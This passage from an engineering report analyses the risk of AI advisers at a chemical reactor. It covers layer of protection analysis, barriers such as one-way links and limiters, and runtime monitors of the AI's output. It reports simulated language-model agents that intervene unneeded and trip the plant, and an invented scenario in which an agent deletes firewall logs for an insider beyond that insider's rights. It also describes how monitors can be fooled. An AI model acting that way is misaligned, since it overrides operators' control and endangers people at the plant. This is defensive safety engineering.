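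That guidance also quotes industry advice that each safety-related alarm should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". This is hard to reconcile with a language model that writes a new answer each time. An owner who wants to claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10 from an alarm would probably have to keep such a model out of the response.

The International Electrotechnical Commission reissued the series in February 2026 without changing the credit limits. The IEC (2026) catalogue lists the new issue as a pack of five existing documents, dated from 2016 to 2020.

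### The example reactor with an adviser

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The owner wants the vessel to burst no more than 10⁻⁵ times a year, which is 10 times in a million years. Cooling fails 0.1 times a year. The alarm response has a PFD of 0.1, and the trip and the relief device each have a PFD of 0.01 . Without an adviser, the vessel bursts

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ times a year

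or once in a million years, which is a tenth of the target.

Now suppose that whenever the cooling fails, the adviser blames a faulty temperature sensor and the operator believes it. The alarm response no longer protects the reactor, so its PFD becomes 1:

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ times a year

This is 10 times in a million years, so the reactor still meets the target, but with no margin.

The adviser can also start the trouble. It recommends less cooling to save energy, the operator accepts, and the mixture begins to overheat. Suppose this happens 0.5 times a year. The alarm still sounds, but the person who has to respond has just accepted the bad advice and may ask the same adviser what is wrong. The analyst therefore gives the operator no credit, and bad advice adds

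0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year

or 50 bursts in a million years. The owner could add a limiter, a separate device that blocks cooling settings below a safe minimum. With a PFD of 0.1, it reduces the 50 bursts to 5. If the limiter is part of the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 does not allow a better PFD than that.

The table adds the two causes together. All figures are bursts in a million years, and the target is 10.

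| Situation | From cooling failures | From bad advice | Total | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Adviser misleads the operator about the alarm | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes, with no margin |
| Bad advice starts upsets | 1 | 50 | 51 | No |
| Adviser does both | 10 | 50 | 60 | No |
| Bad advice starts upsets, with a limiter | 1 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Adviser does both, with a limiter | 10 | 5 | 15 | No |

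The limiter is enough only if the alarm response still works when the cooling fails. If the adviser undermines that response, cooling failures alone use up the whole target, even with a perfect limiter. The owner would then have to make the alarm response independent of the adviser or improve the trip, even though the adviser doesn't operate any valves. A trip with a PFD of 0.005 would halve the last total to 7.5, but it would have to be SIL 2 instead of SIL 1.

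The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.5 upsets a year. If the operator accepts 1,000 recommendations a year, one in 2,000 starts an upset. To meet the target without a limiter, even with a sound alarm response, the rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000, or 0.09 upsets a year. That is almost exactly the lowest rate that IEC 61511 allows an analyst to assume for an ordinary control system. It seems reasonable to apply the same limit to an adviser, which has less of a track record than a controller.

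### How often AI starts an upset

No plant has published a rate for upsets caused by AI advice, but simulations show that they can happen. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a test. The models changed the controllers' targets themselves, so the experiment resembles a plant whose operator accepts every recommendation. Four model configurations each went through 13 scenarios three times, for a total of 156 runs of 48 simulated hours each.

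Three runs ended in a trip. In two of them, the basic controllers would have kept the plant running if GLM-5.2 had not intervened. In the first of these two, the feed composition was varying at random and the pressure was still close to normal. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions in under six hours, causing swings that drained a vessel until its low-level trip acted. In the second, it diagnosed the problem correctly, then changed its diagnosis and responded to a feed failure that did not exist.

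In 60 of the 156 runs, the right decision was to do nothing, but the models intervened in 40 of them. Only one of these interventions caused a trip. One trip in 60 two-day runs is equivalent to about three a year, which is too pessimistic for a real plant because most of the runs included a disturbance or a change of target. Still, 0.5 upsets a year seems plausible for a model that intervenes so often.

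The models also kept the plant running in 59 of another 60 runs in which the basic controllers would have tripped it. But a conventional advanced control scheme and a list of nine fixed rules each prevented all the trips in the same scenarios, so a plant owner could have had this benefit without a language model.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated 20 fault scenarios in a plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and 18 of them stopped the plant when nobody intervened. When language-model agents responded and a further step checked their actions, three of the four models reduced the stops to between 5 and 8. If the agents were counted as a protection layer, this would correspond roughly to a PFD of 0.3 to 0.4, much higher than the 0.1 that an analyst may claim for an operator.

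The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because four of the faults could not be remedied by any single action that Vyas and Mercangöz tried. It also gives them an advantage, because the simulated clock stopped while they were deciding, whereas a real reactor would have kept heating up. Vyas and Mercangöz also warn that an agent can identify a fault correctly and then recommend an action that brings the trip on sooner.

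### Objections to the method

Critics of LOPA object that it multiplies PFDs as if the layers were fully independent, which real layers seldom are. Chambers, who uses the method, concedes that it is not well suited to complex systems and that independence is hard to demonstrate for operators, who both run the process and protect it. If 1 per cent of the failures of the example reactor's trip and relief device had a common cause, the expected total with a limiter and a sound alarm response would rise from 6 to 12 bursts in a million years, and the reactor would miss its target.

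Defenders of LOPA reply that analysts must demonstrate independence rather than assume it, and that a safeguard that fails the test gets no credit. Where dependence is unavoidable, Jahanian recommends a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of component failures lead to the accident. A fault tree can also give partial credit to an alarm response that depends on an adviser. If the adviser misleads the operator about 1 alarm in 20, and the operator would otherwise fail 1 time in 10, the PFD of the alarm response is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, whereas LOPA would have set it to 1. However, the fault tree needs a trustworthy figure for how often the adviser misleads operators, and most plants do not have one.

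Another objection is that values such as 0.1 and 0.01 are often conventions rather than measurements from the plant in question, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If the cooling failure rate and the three PFDs at the example reactor were each three times higher than the analyst estimated, the vessel would burst 81 times as often as estimated.

The usual argument for the rounding, that it errs on the safe side, is a good one for pumps and valves, which have decades of failure records. AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* describes LOPA's rules for making and combining estimates as conservative, and an analyst who expects a pump to fail once in 15 years would normally enter once in 10. The argument is much weaker for an AI adviser, because nobody knows which round number is the cautious one. If bad advice starts between 0.05 and 5 upsets a year, the total for the reactor with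 a limiter is between 1.5 and 51 bursts in a million years. An analyst should report that whole range, not just the middle estimate of 6.

### When an adviser earns credit

If the control-room operator consults an adviser during an alarm, the analyst cannot credit the adviser separately, because that would count the operator's response twice. The response keeps its risk reduction factor of 10 only if the owner can show that the operator would act correctly and in time when the adviser gives no advice or wrong advice. That probably requires displays that work without the adviser and a written procedure that the operator follows before consulting it. If the operator needs the adviser to make sense of the alarm, the analyst should set the PFD of the response to 1.

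An adviser could be credited as part of a separate check. At Chambers's fuel depot, a field operator who does not depend on the control room checks the tank level at set times by separate means, without AI, and can stop the filling. At the example reactor, a second person could use an adviser that estimates the heat output from its own sensors in the jacket water, and could stop the feed through a separate valve. With enough testing to support the PFD, it would be reasonable to claim a risk reduction factor of 10 for that arrangement.

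Claiming a larger risk reduction for the adviser would make it part of a protection system. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect AI to play this role only in rare cases, and note that existing functional safety standards do not cover steps such as preparing data and training a model.

An adviser must count as a cause if an accepted recommendation could start the accident sequence. This includes almost any adviser that suggests settings for a running process. A tool that only looks up pump manuals usually need not count as one.

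An owner can still claim some benefits indirectly. If an adviser helps staff replace failing pumps early, the plant will eventually record fewer cooling failures, and the analyst can use the lower rate. At the example reactor, halving cooling failures would prevent 0.5 bursts per million years, but bad advice from the same adviser would add five over the same period, even with the limiter.

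## Limits on what software may change

The example reactor has several barriers between the adviser and the valves. One is the limiter that reduced bursts caused by bad advice from 50 to 5 per million years. Some barriers prevent the adviser's software from sending commands, while others restrict every command, including the operator's. None of them checks whether the advice is sound, so that must be checked separately.

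Suppose the adviser recommends reducing the cooling-water flow from 50 litres a minute to 45 to save energy. The table lists the barriers to this change, roughly in the order they would apply.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only data access | The adviser altering the readings and settings it works from | Wrong readings, and wrong conclusions from correct ones |
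| One-way transfer out of the control network | Any signal returning to the controllers through that link | Other links, and advice that a person acts on |
| No write permission | Controllers accepting commands from the adviser's account | Commands sent through the operator's account |
| Operator confirmation | Changes that nobody has looked at | Bad changes that the operator believes in |
| Range and rate limits | Settings that are too high, too low or change too fast | Harmful settings within the limits; valves that someone turns by hand |
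| Interlocks | Specific unsafe combinations | Combinations that no designer foresaw |
| Priority of protection over control | A controller's command overriding a trip | Harm that never reaches the trip limit; a trip in bypass |
| Physical write protection of safety controllers | Reprogramming the trip over the network | Mistakes already in the program; changes made while the controller is unlocked |

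### Letting data out and keeping commands out

With read-only access, the adviser's account can read the flow, the temperature and the settings but cannot change them. Software enforces this restriction, so an administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's password, can lift it in a minute. A link that carries data in only one direction is harder to undo.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners, describes a suitable arrangement. The plant's historian, a database of measurements, copies its data outward to a second historian in a buffer network. Office systems query only the second historian, and no connection runs back into the plant. For high-risk sites, NCSC suggests a data diode, whose hardware lets signals pass only one way, so a configuration mistake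 cannot open a return path.

NCSC points out that a diode guarantees only the direction of data flow. A stuck sensor's reading passes through as easily as a correct one. NCSC also considers it bad design to install two diodes in opposite directions with software managing the traffic, because the pair amounts to a two-way link.

One-way transfer prevents the adviser from requesting readings beyond those the engineers chose to export. If the engineers at the example reactor leave out the temperature of the jacket water, the adviser cannot estimate how much heat the vessel is losing. Owners who find this too restrictive can use a firewall that inspects each message, lets requests for data through and blocks commands. This is more flexible, but the protection depends on the firewall's software and settings.

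Denying the adviser write permission protects the controllers even if one of its commands reaches them. This protection fails if the adviser runs on the operator's console under the operator's login, because the controllers cannot distinguish its commands from the operator's. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, describes a related problem in AI agents, which can take actions themselves. In an invented scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not allowed to delete them. The adviser should therefore have its own account, with fewer rights than any operator's.

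### Harmful changes made by hand

Operator confirmation puts a person between the recommendation and the controller. A good confirmation screen shows the present, proposed and minimum flows, and the operator enters the new value. How carefully operators check such screens is a separate problem. Once the operator believes the advice, restrictions on the advisory software no longer help, because the operator is authorized to give the command.

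Bypasses are the most dangerous case. Suppose the cooling has failed and the mixture is at 168 °C and rising. The adviser reports that the controller's and the trip's temperature sensors are both faulty, and recommends bypassing the trip so that a technician can replace its sensor without stopping the plant. The operator turns the bypass key, and the trip logic stops using the sensor's reading. The adviser has sent no command to any controller, and its data link is still one-way.

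Based on the PFDs from the layer of protection analysis, a cooling failure normally bursts the vessel 1 time in 100,000 (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the alarm response and the trip are both lost, only the relief device remains, and the chance rises to 1 in 100.

The limiter checks only the settings sent to the controller, so it cannot stop a technician from closing a hand valve in the cooling pipe either. Defences against such actions must act on the plant itself, as the trip and the relief device do, or restrict who may use the bypass key and the hand valve.

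### Range and rate limits

A limiter between the operator's console and the controller applies equally to bad advice and typing mistakes. A range limit blocks values outside fixed bounds. A rate limit restricts how far a setting may move in a given time, so people can see the effect of one change before making the next.

Suppose the example reactor needs 0.4 litres of water a minute for every litre of feed an hour. At the normal feed of 100 litres an hour, it needs 40 litres of water a minute, so the engineers set the limiter's minimum at 40. The limiter allows the adviser's recommended 45, which is safe.

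Fixed limits can fail when the safe value of one setting depends on another. At the highest permitted feed, 120 litres an hour, the reactor needs 48 litres of water a minute. An adviser could recommend that feed on Monday and a water flow of 40 litres a minute on Tuesday. Both settings are within their limits, but together they leave the reactor 8 litres a minute short. Either the limiter has to check the two settings together, or the engineers have to raise the minimum water flow to 48 litres a minute and give up the energy saving.

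A rate limit alone is weaker still. If it allows a cut of 1 litre a minute every hour, an operator who accepts the largest permitted cut each time reduces the flow from 50 to 30 litres a minute in 20 hours.

### The 737 MAX: a limit on each step

Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar gap. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when its wings met the air at too steep an angle. During development, Boeing raised the stabilizer movement allowed per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS relied on one angle sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly on that sensor's readings, according to an FAA text quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee.

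The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation, not the total. Two activations that the pilots did not correct moved the stabilizer by 5 degrees. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as a "major" hazard. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a blog post on the Lion Air crash, argues that it belonged in the more serious "hazardous" class because repeated activation gave the function unlimited authority.

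A Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 crashed after a single faulty sensor on each plane triggered repeated nose-down commands, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would diagnose such a malfunction quickly. But one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the condition "catastrophic", according to a report quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing employees who knew of this result did not share it with the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

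According to AVweb's *737 MAX*, the redesigned MCAS uses both sensors, cannot give multiple nose-down commands and limits total movement. It switches off if the sensors disagree, and the aircraft can fly without it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* says that little had to change to make a false activation harmless.

MCAS is more useful as a guide to designing limiters than as evidence about advice, because it was not AI and it moved the stabilizer without anyone's approval. At the example reactor, the limiter should restrict the total reduction in cooling as well as each step, and accepting a recommendation should not reset that total. The limiter should also have its own flow sensor, because a fault in the adviser's sensor may have caused the bad advice.

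### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

An interlock prevents an action unless a set condition is met. At the example reactor, an interlock could keep the feed valve shut unless at least 40 litres of water a minute are flowing through the jacket. It works the same way whether a controller or an operator asks to open the valve, and whether or not the operator is following advice.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen when software replaces hardware safeguards. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL made software more responsible for safety in the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware. AECL installed 11 of the machines, and between June 1985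 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses, some of whom died.

After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had noticed them because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but accident records rarely contain a better one.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. Operators could not easily catch the overdoses, because the intense beam saturated the dose sensors, which then indicated a low dose. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

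The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL then added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation is at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner draw the lesson that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. An owner may be tempted to remove an old interlock that keeps interrupting production if an adviser has performed well for a year. Leveson noted in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A plant's list of interlocks should therefore record which ones depend on code.

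### Trip priority and locked safety controllers

Where a plant uses the same valve for control and protection, the trip must have priority at the valve. A typical feed valve needs air pressure to stay open. The controller adjusts this pressure, but the trip can release it, and a spring then closes the valve regardless of the controller's signal. The valve stays shut until someone resets it. Bad advice can still cause harm at that point if it leads the operator to treat the trip as a false alarm and restart the feed into a hot vessel.

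Priority is useless if someone has changed the trip's program. Many safety controllers have a key switch that physically blocks new programs. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious software that researchers named Triton. The controllers had such a switch, but it had been left in the position that allowed programming. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt, but future attackers might avoid the mistake that led to the shutdown.

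A key lock prevents changes to a controller's program only while the controller is locked. Plants can keep the key in a cabinet, log each use and sound an alarm whenever a controller is open to programming. An AI adviser never needs a route to these controllers. The Triton attackers did not use AI, but a two-way link for an adviser would give other attackers one more way in.

### How plants authorise, test and reverse changes

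Sometimes engineers do need to change a controller's program, a trip setting or a limiter's bounds. A sound procedure for the example reactor would go roughly as follows:

1. The person who wants the change writes down the reason, the safety functions it affects and how to undo it.
2. Someone who did not propose it repeats the relevant part of the hazard analysis. Reducing the limiter's minimum from 40 to 35 litres a minute looks like a small edit, but it invalidates the figures that relied on 40. Boeing's change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees called for the same treatment.
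3. Engineers test the change on a separate copy of the system, then on real hardware that is not running the plant.
4. An authorised person unlocks the controller, installs the change, compares the installed version with the approved one and locks the controller again.
5. Technicians test the whole function. For the trip, they feed in a sensor signal that rises past 180 °C and watch the valve close. This would expose a trip temperature entered as 280.
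6. The site keeps the old version and decides in advance what would make it go back.

Independent review matters because people make mistakes in the tests too. When AECL submitted test results for a software correction, an FDA reviewer noticed that the data showed the opposite of what AECL intended. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* reports that the FAA approved all the design changes to the aircraft itself and delegated none of the approvals to Boeing. An adviser that drafts a change, writes its test and summarises the results for the reviewer would remove much of this independence.

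Attackers can also use maintenance to hide their activity. NCSC notes that staff may switch off some monitoring rules during planned work to avoid false alarms. It wants the security team to know when the work ends so that the rules are switched back on, and it wants someone to verify that the maintenance is genuine. Emergency access that skips the normal controls should trigger the security team's most serious alarm.

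A bypass is a temporary change and needs similar control. It should have a second person's approval, an expiry time, a visible warning in the control room and some other protection while it lasts. Even short bypasses matter, because with the trip out of service, cooling failures would burst the vessel 100 times in a million years instead of once. If the trip is bypassed for 1 per cent of the year, which is less than four days, the average rate roughly doubles.

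Undoing a software change does not undo its effect on the plant. If the cooling flow has been too low for an hour, restoring the old setting does not remove the heat that has built up, and the reaction may already be giving off heat faster than full cooling can remove it. Limits therefore have to keep a harmful change from going too far before anyone decides to undo it.

### The December 2025 guidance

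CISA and its partner agencies recommend many of these barriers in their guidance of 3 December 2025. They ask owners to understand AI's risks, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also advise checking whether an established technology would do the job before buying an AI system.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. They place AI within the Purdue model, which ranks industrial networks from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies allow for AI that supports operators' decisions at level 3, which covers the supervision of a whole site.

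The agencies urge caution with AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person must step in. Recommendations from more passive systems can go through the plant's existing change procedure. That procedure works for a proposal to replace a pump next month, but not for advice during an alarm, when the operator has 15 minutes to respond.

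The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for the AI's performance below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Owners' safety procedures should cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it. At the example reactor, the ordinary controller and alarm display should keep working if the adviser stops.

Falling back to manual control is harder. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Owners who plan to rely on manual operation should rehearse it, especially since CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills it requires.

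The strongest statement in the guidance is that large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may be unreliable and can hallucinate. This does not clearly rule out LLM advisers, since the operator formally makes the decision. But the agencies also warn that giving decision-makers false information can create unsafe conditions. The safest reading is that nobody should have to rely on an LLM's answer to keep the plant safe.

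The agencies recommend that owners ask for contracts that let them disable AI features, and that they ask suppliers to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice. They also recommend that logs record the AI's actions under an identity distinct from that of any ordinary user or machine. They leave open whether current tools for explaining a model's output are adequate for industrial plants.

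Following the document is voluntary, and it does not override existing law. An owner who ignores it breaks no rule unless a regulator or a contract separately requires the same measures.

### Official guidance in 2026

NCSC and its partners have since set out principles for connections, as goals rather than minimum requirements. Monitoring and analytics systems should observe and analyse a plant, not command it. Owners should check whether operations can continue by hand if a connection fails, and should prepare and test a plan for isolating the plant from outside networks. A one-way link can stay up during isolation, so an outside adviser could continue to receive data.

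In April 2026, CISA (2026) and other US government departments published a guide to applying "zero trust" to industrial systems. Under this approach, a user or device does not gain trust merely by being inside the network.

The May 2026 guidance on AI agents deals mainly with office IT and refers readers to the December document for governance in industrial plants. It is stricter in some respects. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. If an adviser at the example reactor is ever allowed to change a setting, it should not be able to classify its own change as minor.

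Calls for binding rules have so far focused on government property. In *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, Greig (2026) reports that after cyberattacks on hundreds of American water systems, an industry coalition urged CISA in October 2026 to set mandatory security standards for industrial equipment owned by federal agencies. Those standards would not cover a privately owned chemical plant.

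## Automatic checks on the AI's output

The limiter at the example reactor blocks cooling settings below a fixed minimum but lets through every bad recommendation above it. An owner can catch some of these with a monitor, a simpler, separately justified component that checks the AI's inputs, internal signals or outputs and triggers a fallback when it detects a problem. A monitor usually cannot calculate the right recommendation to compare with the AI's. Adelard points out that if conventional software could find the right answer for every input, the owner would be expected to install that software instead. Monitors therefore check for indirect signs of trouble, and Adelard describes three kinds.

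| Monitor | What it checks | At the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are within the range the system can handle | The feed is between 80 and 110 litres an hour, and the sensors agree with each other |
| Health | Whether signals inside the model suggest trouble | The model's confidence in its diagnosis, or whether the diagnosis changes when a reading moves by 0.1 °C |
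| Behaviour | Whether the output is within safe bounds | The recommended water flow is enough for the present feed |

### Environment monitors and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest environment monitor compares each reading with a minimum and a maximum. This misses unusual combinations of normal values, such as a normal feed with hardly any heat coming off. Vyas and Mercangöz used a statistical method to detect such combinations in their simulated plant. The method learned how 42 signals usually move together from 3,040 samples of normal running. It then calculated two numbers, one for how far the plant had moved along its usual patterns and one for how far the readings departed from those patterns.

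In one test, the method confirmed a biased pressure sensor within a minute, because the reading no longer fitted the others. Confirming a gradually failing valve took 8.5 minutes, more than half the time the example reactor's operator may have between the alarm and the trip. The method can also give false warnings. If 1 normal reading in 100 exceeded the limit and readings came every half minute, each number would give about 29 false warnings a day, so Vyas and Mercangöz required three high readings in a row.

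The task is harder when the inputs are images or text, because engineers may not be able to define the acceptable range in a form software can check. The usual alternative is a detector that learns from the AI's training data to flag unfamiliar inputs, but it has many of the same weaknesses as the AI. Adelard concludes that owners should not rely heavily on such detectors at present.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for this caution. Many detectors measure whether an input has unusual features or makes the model uncertain, which is different from whether the input is new. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so a detector based on its features scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5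 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors based on uncertainty, when set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, also accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average. Detection improved only slowly with larger models.

An adviser trained to tell pump faults from sensor faults could likewise confidently label a new kind of fault as a pump fault. Process measurements are simpler than photographs, and the statistical method above does not depend on a classifier, so the figures for images probably overstate the problem at a chemical plant. But a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions well will tend to withdraw the adviser just when the operator most wants help, because a serious upset is unfamiliar almost by definition, though withdrawing the adviser is still better than showing the operator a guess.

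### Health monitors and confidence scores

Many models can attach a confidence value to an answer. Developers may train the model to produce this value, calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or derive it from how much the answer changes when the input changes slightly. All three methods measure the model's own workings, so a model that represents the plant incorrectly can still give stable answers with high confidence values. Adelard therefore says nobody should treat the value as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation.

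*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 by asking them to answer questions and state how likely they were to be right. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. The gap was much wider on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34.2 per cent confidence and were right 9.6 per cent of the time. On easy questions they were often too cautious, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the errors.

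Newer designs may state their confidence more accurately. Across all the age-at-death questions, the five reasoning models in the study stated an average confidence of 53.5 per cent and got 54.2 per cent right. Michael and colleagues also found that answers with higher confidence were more often right. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence was largely independent of accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, and for five of them confidence either did not predict correctness or was higher for wrong answers. The usefulness of a confidence score evidently depends on the model and the task, so an owner has to measure it on the plant's own alarms.

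*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a robot planner called KnowNo, which offers one way to do this. At the example reactor, engineers would collect several hundred past alarms with known causes and have the adviser score the possible causes of each. They would then set a threshold so that the true cause scores above it for, say, 95 per cent of the alarms. If only one cause passes the threshold when a new alarm sounds, the screen shows that cause. If several pass, the adviser has no clear answer and the operator goes to the written procedure.

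The 95 per cent figure holds only if new alarms resemble the old ones. It is also an average over all alarms, so the adviser could be wrong more than 1 time in 20 when only one cause remains.

### Behaviour monitors and the three regions

Adelard distinguishes three regions that help to set the bounds for a behaviour monitor. The safe region contains the conditions in which the system, including the AI, remains safe according to the hazard analysis. The effective region contains the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI works. The operational envelope contains the conditions in which the owner expects to use the AI, and should lie inside both other regions.

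At the example reactor, the safe region contains every combination of feed and water with at least 0.4 litres of water a minute for each litre of feed an hour. Suppose the supplier tested the adviser at feeds between 80 and 110 litres an hour. A feed of 115 litres an hour with 50 litres of water a minute is safe, since the reactor needs only 46, but it is outside the tested range, so nobody knows how good the adviser is there. A feed of 100 with 38 litres of water is within the tested range but unsafe, since the reactor needs 40. The owner might choose an operational envelope with feeds from 90 to 105 litres an hour and at least 5 per cent more water than the reactor needs. Even within that envelope, the adviser may fail between the points that the supplier tested.

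Tight bounds are easier to justify but limit how much water the adviser can save. At the normal feed of 100, the plant uses 50 litres of water a minute and needs 40. If the monitor accepts only recommendations between 48 and 50, at least 8 litres a minute remain in reserve, but the adviser can save at most 4 per cent of the water. If it accepts anything down to 42, the adviser can save up to 16 per cent, but the reserve for warm cooling water or a partly blocked jacket can fall to 2 litres a minute. An owner who can justify only the narrow range should consider whether the savings are worth the adviser's cost.

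Bounds like these do not work on a language model's free text. Vyas and Mercangöz instead made their agents choose from a short list of commands, with at most three in a plan, so that ordinary software could reject unknown commands and out-of-range values. An AI adviser could do the same and use free text only to explain its advice.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long had a way to use a complex controller that they cannot fully verify, called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. More general names for the approach are runtime assurance and safety filtering.

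Simplex is attractive because the safety argument rests on the simple controller and the switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that engineers can change the complex controller without verifying those two parts again. The simple controller also doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. For example, a backup that can only slow and stop a car is good enough, even if it can't drive the car to its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

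The complex controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

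With an AI adviser, the complex part is the adviser, and the fallback is to withhold its recommendation and return to written procedures. At the example reactor this could work as follows:

1. The adviser sends its recommendation to the monitor instead of the operator's screen.
2. The monitor reads the plant state from its own sensors. It checks that conditions are inside the operational envelope, that the recommended setting is in the safe region and that enough time remains before the trip.
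3. If all the checks pass, the screen shows the recommendation. Otherwise it states that no recommendation is available, gives the reason and names the procedure to follow.
4. The monitor keeps checking while the recommendation is on the screen, and removes it if conditions change.
5. Advice returns once the plant has been back inside the envelope for a set time, such as ten minutes.

The waiting time in the last step prevents the screen from flickering between advice and no advice. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, has the same problem with switching between controllers when the boundary for leaving the complex controller is too close to the boundary for returning to it.

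This version is weaker than the original because withholding advice does not change the state of the plant. If the operator reduced the cooling flow an hour ago on the adviser's recommendation, hiding the next recommendation will not restore it. The fallback screen should therefore list the recommendations the operator recently accepted, along with the previous settings, and the procedure should begin by restoring those settings. The trip is still necessary whatever the monitor does.

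The monitor can also fail. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) cites work by Kaczmarek that treats a monitor as an imperfect sensor, with a measured miss rate, a false alarm rate and a delay. If the monitor at the example reactor caught 80 per cent of the recommendations that would start an upset, it would reduce the illustrative 0.5 upsets a year to 0.1, and the resulting bursts from 50 to 10 in a million years. That calculation fails if an attack or a shared sensor fault gives the monitor false readings that make a dangerous state look exactly like a normal one, so step 2 requires separate sensors.

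### Working out when to switch

A monitor that waits until the plant crosses a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore says that control should switch to the safe controller when the system leaves the states from which that controller can still recover.

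For the example reactor, that point depends on how fast the mixture can warm and how long the fallback takes to work:

threshold = limit − fastest rise × total delay

The limit is the trip temperature of 180 °C, and the fastest rise is 1 °C a minute. The total delay is the time from the mixture reaching the threshold to the written procedure taking effect. Suppose the sensor takes half a minute to respond, the monitor checks every half minute, the operator needs two minutes to find and carry out the first step, and the extra water needs two minutes to stop the rise. That makes five minutes, so

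threshold = 180 − 1 × 5 = 175 °C

The alarm sounds at 165 °C, so the operator may have only ten minutes to use the adviser before the monitor withdraws it. A more cautious owner would withdraw it as soon as the alarm sounds.

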